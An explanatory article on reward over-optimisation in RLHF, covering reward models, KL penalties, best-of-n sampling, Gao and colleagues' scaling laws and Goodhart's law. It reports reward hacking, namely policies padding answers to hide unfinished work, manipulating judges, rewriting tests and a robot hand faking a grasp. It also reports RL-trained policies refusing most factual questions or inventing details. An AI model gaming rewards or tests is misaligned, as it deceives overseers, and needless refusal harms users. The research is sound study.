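# Reward over-optimisation against a fixed reward model, and why larger policies may gain less from RLHF

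## Reward models, policies and KL distance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The reward model only estimates what people prefer. Mild optimisation against it usually improves the answers, but hard optimisation can make them worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

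The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

RLHF starts from a model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those responses. The resulting model usually serves as the initial policy, against which researchers measure later changes.

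More demonstrations would help only to a point, because good ones are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to a single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, cautioning that political positions change, and wins the comparison. The label records only which answer was chosen, not why. The winning answer was correct, but it was also longer and more hedged, and a model trained on such labels can learn to favour any of these features.

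The reward model itself is typically a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To connect numbers with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

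P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response that the annotator preferred and y_l the one that lost. If the reward model puts the winner 1 point ahead, that pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If it puts the winner 1 point behind, the pair contributes 1.31, so pairs in the wrong order pull hardest on the parameters.

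The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and a reward of 2 means nothing on its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. The formula assumes that all annotators share one scale of preference. Real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted rewards. The scores are therefore likely to contain errors even before optimisation starts.

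### Optimising while the reward model stays frozen

In the setting that matters here, the reward model is fixed: nobody retrains it while the policy changes. Its score is the proxy reward, because it stands in for a quality that is slow and costly to measure. (Experimenters who need a great many measurements often let a second, larger reward model play the part of the human judges, and they call its score the gold reward.)

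The classic algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses more probable if they scored better than a separate value function predicted. It limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. The policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. The changes still accumulate, and after enough updates the reward model is scoring text quite unlike the text in its training comparisons.

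Best-of-n sampling is much simpler than reinforcement learning but can compete with it. It draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This changes no parameters, but every answer requires n times as much generation. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that with WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

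### KL distance and the penalty on it

To compare a lightly optimised policy with a heavily optimised one, researchers need a measure of how far each has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the optimised policy π from the initial policy π_init:

KL(π ‖ π_init) = the average of log [π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)] over responses y that π generates

With natural logarithms, KL distance is measured in nats. It is easy to estimate by generating responses with the optimised policy, subtracting each response's log-probability under the initial policy from its log-probability under the optimised policy, and averaging the differences. Suppose the optimised policy always gives the same response, to which the initial policy gave a probability of one in a thousand. The KL is then log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. More generally, if optimisation restricts the policy to a subset of its original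 responses without changing their relative odds, the KL is minus the log of the probability the initial policy gave to that subset.

"KL distance" is a loose name, because the quantity does not meet the formal conditions for a distance, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. For example, it is not symmetric. It is large when the new policy favours responses that the old one hardly ever gave, and much smaller when the new policy only drops some of the old ones. Every change in behaviour also adds to it, including changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using it to compare how much different algorithms optimise. Within one algorithm it gives clean trends, and they plot their results against its square root, d.

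KL also enters the training objective itself. The standard version of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

expected proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_init)

where β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_init(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_init) − r/β. Absorbing the second term into π_init as a factor exp(r/β) and normalising gives the KL divergence of π from the reweighted distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy is the reweighted distribution.

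The best policy under the penalty is thus the initial policy with each response's probability reweighted by exp(score/β). If two responses' scores differ by 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The reweighting treats deserved reward and error alike, so if the reward model overrates a response by half a point, the error raises that response's odds about 150-fold at β = 0.1. Responses with zero probability under the initial policy still have zero probability after reweighting. Two initial policies of different sizes will generally lead to different optimal policies, at different KL distances, under the same reward model and the same β.

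PPO only approximates this optimum. An early method set a target KL and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. A target or ceiling on KL is called a KL budget. Small constant values of β later became standard. Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations in 2026, but it is becoming less common outside RLHF. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert notes that the training recipes of the GLM-5 and Kimi models omit it. Many recipes for reasoning models also omit it. Their reward typically comes from a program that checks the answer, which is much less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model.

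The equations that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward also contain a β, but it is a coefficient estimated from finished experiments. It describes how strongly the gains bend downwards as d grows and is unrelated to the KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses β in both senses within a few pages.

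### What best-of-n costs in KL

For best-of-n nobody has to estimate the KL from samples, since a formula gives it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula above follows from ranking all possible responses by proxy reward and giving each its percentile u under the initial policy. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the single-draw probability of a response at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning responses gives the formula.

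The KL distance for best-of-n is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, at n = 1,000, and 11.00 − 1.00, or 10.0 nats, at n = 60,000. Taking sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats, so best-of-n suits only modest amounts of optimisation. Restricting the policy to the best 1 in 370 of its responses also gives a KL distance of about 5.9 nats, and restricting it to the best 1 in 22,000 gives about 10 nats.

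The formula doesn't include the reward model or the size of the policy. An experimenter who runs best-of-1,000 on a small and a large policy can therefore assign both the same KL distance, 5.9 nats, which makes the method convenient for comparing policy sizes.

The usual formula for the KL distance of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, can overstate the true distance. Earlier papers had treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy has two equally likely responses, the most that selection can do is pick the better one every time. The KL therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error arises because the same response can be drawn more than once. If no response has a probability above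 δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a billion, this bound is a negligible 0.002 nats for n = 1,000, but it is 7 nats for n = 60,000, which is too loose to guarantee much. Long free-form answers usually have probabilities far below one in a billion, so the formula should be safe for them, but it may be inaccurate for prompts that invite a yes or a no.

### Goodhart's law and an early case

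Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that predates language models, expresses the general worry about proxies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found an early, clear case of over-optimisation in RLHF. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts using human comparisons, and people preferred the models' summaries to human-written reference summaries. The team also varied how strongly it optimised against one of its reward models. People preferred the lightly optimised summaries to those of the initial policy. With further optimisation, people's approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and the most heavily optimised summaries were worse than the initial policy's. By then, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

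Those models were from the GPT-3 generation, so we can infer little from their results about how far a policy can be optimised against a present-day reward model. OpenAI estimated that in that period, on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL distance of about 10 nats before true quality began to drop. Reaching the same distance with best-of-n would have taken an n of around 60,000.

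A developer with a fixed reward model therefore needs to know how far they can safely optimise against it, and whether the limit depends on the KL distance, the reward model or the preference data used to train it. Another question is what changes when only the policy grows. Gao and colleagues found that their larger policy gained less from the same reward model but did not over-optimise more, even though one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's mistakes sooner.

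## How true quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues

An experimenter has to judge a policy's responses at many stages of optimisation to find when its answers start getting worse, and repeat this for other reward models. This is very expensive with human judges, because neighbouring stages differ only slightly in quality and each point on the curve therefore needs many comparisons. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a large reward model as the judge, and later experiments on over-optimisation still use their set-up.

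### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. Its score counted as true quality in the experiment. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on demonstrations people had written for InstructGPT.

The policy first generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response was always labelled as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 back for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They also trained two smaller models, but dropped them because they hardly beat chance. They then optimised the policy against one frozen proxy at a time, with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy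 reward and the gold reward throughout. PPO had no KL penalty except in the runs that tested it.

One pool of N responses per prompt is enough to measure the whole best-of-n curve up to n = N, even though a single trial at n = 60,000 takes 60,000 responses. The experimenter sorts the pool by proxy reward and calculates the probability that each response would rank first in a random draw of n from the pool. The response ranked i-th from the bottom ranks first only if it is drawn and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 below it. This has probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward for each n.

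In an online discussion of the paper, Gao distinguished three places where things can go wrong: the reward model becomes less reliable on responses unlike its training data, it does not fit that data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what people actually want. The gold model experiment covers only the first two. The third occurred in earlier work at OpenAI, where a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, because the people judging it chose what looked right to them. According to the summary that opens the discussion, this third gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective.

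Another worry is that the gold model resembles the proxies too closely. All of them are GPT-3 models with a scalar output, so they probably make some of the same errors, and a response that both the gold model and the proxy overrate counts as good. If they do share errors, the measured decline in quality understates the real one.

One of the paper's examples shows that the gold model makes mistakes. The prompt is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses according to a 12M proxy is "A sponge", which is correct. The best of 100 is a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower gold reward (−0.34 against 0.48), as one would expect from over-optimisation. But the best of 30,000 is an answer about a pothole, and its gold reward is 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gold reward fluctuates like this on single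 prompts, and a clean curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

### Two equations for the rise and fall

On average, gold reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL distance, because for small changes KL behaves like the square of a distance: a change twice as large costs about four times as much KL. One equation fitted the best-of-n curves and another the RL curves:

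Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gold reward, set to zero at the initial policy. The constants a and b, which Gao and colleagues call α and β, depend on the optimisation method, the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data. Roughly, a governs how fast quality improves early on, and b governs how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of Goodhart effect.

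To find the peak for best-of-n, take the derivative of ad − bd², which is a − 2bd, and set it to zero. The peak lies at d = a/(2b), and putting this back into the equation gives a gold reward of R = a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For RL, the gold reward is R = d(a − b·log d), and its derivative with respect to d is a − b·log d − b. The derivative is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that distance a − b·log d equals b, so the peak gold reward is R = bd.

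The constants in the following examples are invented, but as in the real curves, RL peaks later and somewhat higher.

| | Best-of-n (a = 0.6, b = 0.12) | RL (a = 0.36, b = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |

In the best-of-n example, gold reward peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Best-of-12 already achieves a gold reward of 0.56, three quarters of the maximum. Because the curve is a parabola, going half the distance d to the peak always yields 75% of the gain, and half the distance takes only a quarter of the KL. Gold reward falls just as gradually past the peak, dropping only from 0.75 to 0.70 by n = 60,000, and wiping out the gain would take about 200 billion samples. With constants like these, overshooting in best-of-n would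 mostly waste computation.

RL can do more damage because it has no comparable limit on how far it moves from the initial policy. The gain in true quality falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. A long training run without a KL penalty can reach that point.

### How far to trust the equations

Gao and colleagues chose their equation for best-of-n when they had only seen results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the extrapolated curves predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit from a two-parameter curve chosen after seeing the data, although the test extended the range of d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

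The evidence for the RL equation is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted its constants to the low-KL part of each curve and checked them against the rest, but they had chosen the equation's form by trying candidates on their existing curves.

The RL equation also fails near zero. Its slope is a − b − b·log d, which grows without limit as d shrinks towards zero, so the equation implies that quality improves at an infinite rate as the policy first moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the initial slope finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(a − b·d^γ), also has a finite initial slope, but it needs a third constant, and the best-fitting γ was so small that the curve nearly matched the logarithmic one. The logarithm is therefore a convenient description over the range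 they measured, but it is unreliable for very lightly optimised policies.

The proxy reward was harder to model than the true reward. It seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d at larger distances, but a straight line fitted badly even for best-of-n, and extrapolations to higher KL were systematically too low. This is a little odd, since the optimiser works directly on the proxy reward, which might have been expected to make it easier to model.

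The numbers all come from GPT-3 models in 2022, and a and b would need to be refitted for any other system. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in the WebGPT environment.

### What a better reward model changes

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the size of the proxy reward model. Each tenfold increase in its parameters shifted both best-of-n constants by about the same amount. For RL, they could use the same value of a for every proxy, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew.

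Small changes in b matter far more for RL than for best-of-n, because b appears in the exponent of the formula for the RL peak. If a somewhat larger reward model lowers b from 0.12 to 0.11 in both examples above, the best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 to 7.4 nats and its gold reward rises by 9%. The RL peak moves from 55 to 94 nats and its gold reward rises by 20%. This sensitivity also makes it hard to use the RL equation to decide when to stop, since a slight error in estimating b shifts the predicted peak substantially.

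The constants changed smoothly with reward model size, so the peak gold reward could be predicted for a given size. A developer without a gold model would still need human evaluations at several distances to fit a and b, and might already see from those evaluations where the curve turns.

More preference data also helped. With a 12M proxy, larger datasets gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, though the constants changed less regularly with dataset size than with reward-model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and after 2,000 comparisons the loss was still 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The proxies therefore lacked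 distinct examples, and extra training steps could not make up for that.

Larger reward models did not pass this threshold noticeably earlier than small ones. Gao and colleagues mention that other internal findings at OpenAI contradicted this, so the result may be specific to their set-up. An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also casts doubt on a universal threshold. It used proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a single smooth curve in the number of comparisons closely fitted the peak gold reward over the whole range. The smallest proxy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, may have been able to learn from so few examples because the Qwen3 family was pretrained far more thoroughly than GPT-3.

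Gao and colleagues proposed that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimisation, regardless of the mix of model size and data behind that loss, and found weak evidence for this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later found evidence against it when they trained five 44M reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Optimising against the model with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so validation loss may still separate good reward models from bad ones, but it apparently cannot rank similar ones.

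### Why RL uses so much more KL than best-of-n

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. This is partly because the two methods search differently. Best-of-n always draws from the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas each PPO step starts from where the previous one ended. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

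The other part is KL wasted on changes that don't affect the reward. Best-of-n changes the probability of a response only according to its rank in proxy reward, so hardly any of its KL comes from features that the reward model ignores. PPO updates a network's parameters using a limited sample of responses, so unrelated behaviours can shift along with the ones that earned the reward. If the initial policy starts half its answers with "Sure" and the optimised one starts all of them that way, this adds 0.69 nats, even if the word affects neither reward model's score.

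Recent work suggests that RL's extra KL is avoidable in principle. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the largest reward gain any method could achieve at a given KL distance, for one safety task and one summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, and DPO trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The comparison does not count the compute best-of-n needs to generate its samples.

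The difference between the methods explains why Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare them. In the invented examples, best-of-n peaks at about 6 nats and RL at 55, but this doesn't mean that RL is nine times as safe. KL can also miss a serious change in behaviour. If a policy changes its behaviour completely on one prompt in a thousand, and KL on that prompt rises by 7 nats, the average KL rises by only 0.007 nats, which is too little for anyone monitoring it to notice.

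Gao and colleagues therefore also compared RL and best-of-n at equal proxy reward, where the two methods look much more alike. RL initially needs a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. At least with these models, RL produced the better policy in the end despite its large KL divergence from the initial policy.

### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

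Over-optimisation sets in as the policy moves away from its starting point, and a penalty on KL limits that movement. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B reward model with penalties of different strengths, and found that the curves of gold reward against KL distance coincided. A run with a penalty settled at a certain distance, and a run without one had the same gold reward when it passed that distance. Stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment would therefore have achieved the same gold reward as using the penalty.

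The two routes still lead to different policies. At equal KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward, as expected, but their gold reward was no higher, so the gap between the two was larger. Because of this, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other RL experiments.

A reader in the online discussion pointed out that this cannot hold for every reward model. If the proxy agreed closely enough with the gold model, more proxy reward per nat would have to mean more gold reward per nat. Gao had no firm explanation, but offered one guess in reply: penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given KL, and those extra steps do something strange, perhaps exploiting the proxy further in a way that would disappear with a sufficiently good reward model.

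Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO, and they warned that they had seen signs that this result in particular was sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter fixes before training. In the discussion, Gao added that the effect had not appeared under some other settings, although it had reappeared in other environments, and expressed less confidence in it than in the paper's other results. PPO also limits each update, which slows the growth of KL even when the explicit penalty is zero, so no run was entirely unrestrained.

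Lambert takes the opposite view in the textbook, writing that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the claim about steps but don't support the claim that over-optimisation is reduced.

Later experiments mostly seem consistent with the idea that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy with PPO against single reward models, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate the decline in gold reward, and this considerably reduced the final gold reward. That would be expected if a strong penalty stops the policy well before its gold reward peaks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly reports that policies trained with KL penalties improved consistently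 in gold reward only while they stayed close to the initial policy. The paper's explanation is that distance from the initial policy is a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable, because the permitted distance includes some responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data and excludes others that it could score reliably.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Gao and colleagues for the point that a penalty may not improve performance, but warn that omitting it risks exploitation when the reward comes from a learned model. The early-stopping result does not weaken this warning, because a developer who drops the penalty still needs some measure of true quality to decide when to stop, just as they would to choose a good β.

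### Later experiments with people and newer models

The rise and fall also appears when people do both the labelling and the judging. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator of human feedback and checked it against 16 crowdworkers. They optimised Meta's open model LLaMA 7B with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. As the proxy reward rose, people preferred the resulting answers more often at first, then less often. The paper plots these results against proxy reward rather than KL, so they confirm the general shape but do not test either equation.

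Dubois and colleagues also replaced the crowdworkers with a single GPT-4 prompt, for both labelling and judging, and the decline disappeared. GPT-4 rated best-of-1,024 much higher than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO. The decline came back when they mixed 13 simulated annotators and flipped some labels at random. The single prompt agreed with the majority human view at least as well as this noisier mix did, but its labels were much more consistent. A single annotation differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time for GPT-4 and 35% of the time for people. They suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can then exploit sooner.

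The labels Gao and colleagues used in 2022 contained no noise. Their gold reward still declined, so the decline does not require noise, but they also used some very small reward models and ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples. With human labels of ordinary quality, true quality probably peaks earlier than their curves suggest.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. They used a 1.4B policy from the Pythia family, proxy reward models of 7M to 1.3B parameters, and a 7B gold reward model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences. Reward-model size and data had effects similar to those in the original experiment. For best-of-n, they were limited to 12,500 samples, or a KL distance of 8.4 nats, and found the decline hard to see in that range until they flipped 25% of the labels, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Their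 PPO runs reached KL distances of 150 and more, but these are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' distances because Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which matches the true KL only while the policies are close.

Aouad and colleagues ran a much larger version of the best-of-n half, with a 70B gold model, proxies of up to 4B parameters and as many as 8,192 samples per prompt. They focused on how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of data. They left training policies with RL and collecting human preferences to future work.

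Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence for RL on newer models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 policies of between 1 and 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models built on the same two base models, and used the average of two 8B reward models as the gold reward. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they used a KL penalty throughout, normally with β = 0.005. Proxy reward rose steadily over the 600 training steps, while gold reward levelled off and then hardly fell. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and showed no significant drop afterwards. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

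Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, and their other runs are consistent with this. When they reduced the penalty to 0.001, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. The larger drop is still small and comes from a single exploratory run. If the penalty works like early stopping, these policies stopped near the peak, and we cannot tell from this experiment how steeply gold reward falls after it for current models.

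A policy's behaviour can change greatly while its gold score stays flat. Before RL, the Qwen policy left 10% of plain factual questions unanswered and the Llama policy 21%. After training against the Llama proxy, they left 67% and 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy kept answering. When Wang and colleagues asked about studies, towns and companies that do not exist, these policies made up details in 97% to 100% of cases.

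## Goodhart explanations for the gap and the decline

In the gold-model experiments, a gap opened between proxy and gold reward, and gold reward eventually fell. Random error in the reward model easily explains the gap, but it can explain the fall only if the error has some further property. Researchers have proposed several such properties, and their proposals differ on where the decline should begin.

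### Four Goodhart effects, with response length as the example

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a metric can break its relationship with the goal behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Response length can illustrate all four. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), people tend to prefer long responses, and reward models learn this bias.

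Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A high score can reflect high quality or a lucky error, so selecting for high scores selects for some of both. If a reward model uses length as a rough sign of quality, its highest-scoring answers will be good on average, but some will merely be long, so the scores will overstate the group's overall quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone.

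Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the metric was a good guide. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model extends the rule to lengths outside that data, where extra words no longer help. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. In the first, the true relationship was always a curve but looked straight over the observed range. In the second, the relationship changes at some point, as it would if readers stopped reading after the second page.

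Causal Goodhart arises when a metric is correlated with the goal but raising the metric does not advance the goal. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an intervention, and selection alone is not enough. Best-of-n only selects among answers the initial policy would have written, and a long answer is still likely to be long because it is informative. A policy trained with PPO can learn to pad. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart, and expect the two to look alike in their data.

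In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals deliberately exploits the metric. For example, a policy that has worked out that the reward model scores longer answers higher might pad its answer to hide that it had not done the task. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this and warned that their equations might stop holding once models became capable of it. We can't assume that current systems are too weak. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list manipulating the judge and rewriting the tests among the known forms of reward hacking.

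### Normal noise opens a gap but causes no decline

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let X be the true quality of a response, Z the reward model's error, and U = X + Z the proxy reward. Suppose X and Z are independent and normally distributed. To find the average quality of responses with a given score, take the quantity X − kU and choose k so that it is uncorrelated with U:

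Cov(X − kU, U) = Var(X) − k·(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so X − kU has the same average whatever the score is. Therefore

E[X | U = u] = E[X] + k·(u − E[U])

The expected gain in true quality is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by k. If quality and error have equal variances, k is one half, so a response with a proxy reward 2 points above the mean is expected to be only 1 point above the mean in true quality. Gao and colleagues prove this identity for normal error and show that it holds approximately when the error is small and bounded.

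The following table applies the identity to best-of-n when X and Z both have variance 1. The expected maximum of n normal draws gives the proxy gain, and half of that gain is an increase in true reward.

| n | d (square root of KL) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true quality | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

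The gap keeps widening, but true quality never falls. More noise would make k smaller and flatten the gains, but it couldn't make true quality fall, because k is a ratio of variances and can't be negative. True quality in the table is almost exactly proportional to d, at 0.92 to 0.95 points per unit. Normally distributed noise therefore produces the a·d term in the best-of-n equation R = d(a − b·d) but leaves b at about zero.

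*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how to correct for it by multiplying the proxy gain by k. This corrects the estimate of the true gain, but if k is the same for every response, the scores keep their order and best-of-n picks the same response as before.

Dropping the independence assumption does not produce a turn either, as long as quality and error are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that under strong selection the ratio of true gain to proxy gain becomes

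(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2·Cov(X, Z))

This is again a constant. It can be negative if the error is large and strongly negatively correlated with quality, but then optimisation lowers quality from the start instead of raising it first.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring responses shrinks towards zero even while their average quality keeps rising, a case they call benign. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, proposes monitoring training runs by tracking the rolling correlation between proxy and true reward, and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of Goodhart's law. But a weakening correlation may only mean that the policy's remaining responses all score about equally well, so a developer would also need to check the average true reward.

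### Blaming the decline on unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues read the constant a in their equations as reflecting regressional Goodhart. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, so the difference between its slope and a gives the part of the optimisation that goes to noise. Normally distributed noise can't bend the curve, so they expect b, which makes the curve bend, to come mostly from extremal Goodhart. As the policy moves away from the responses in the reward model's training comparisons, the score becomes a worse guide to quality. On this reading, b falls steadily as reward models get larger because larger models score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

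This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to gold reward and did not measure how unfamiliar the responses were. The best-of-n results also fit the interpretation less well than the RL results do. The reward models were trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses, and best-of-n samples from the initial policy too, so the responses it selects are rare but come from the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 60,000 answers to one prompt may still be more extreme than almost anything in the training data, so the extremal explanation could still hold, but "leaving the training distribution" is a loose description of it.

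Proxies of every size shared the same constant a in the RL equation. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero and gold reward equals a, which implies that all the proxies produced about the same gold reward at a KL distance of 1 nat. If a reflected noise in the reward model, one would expect the largest proxies to do better even there. The equation is unreliable at small distances, though, so this counts only mildly against that interpretation.

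A direct test would compare responses with the same proxy reward, some typical of the reward model's training data and some unusual. If the extremal account is right, the unusual ones should have much lower gold reward. Another test would train a new proxy on the same number of comparisons, with some taken from heavily optimised policies. The decline should then shrink, while the shortfall from noise should remain.

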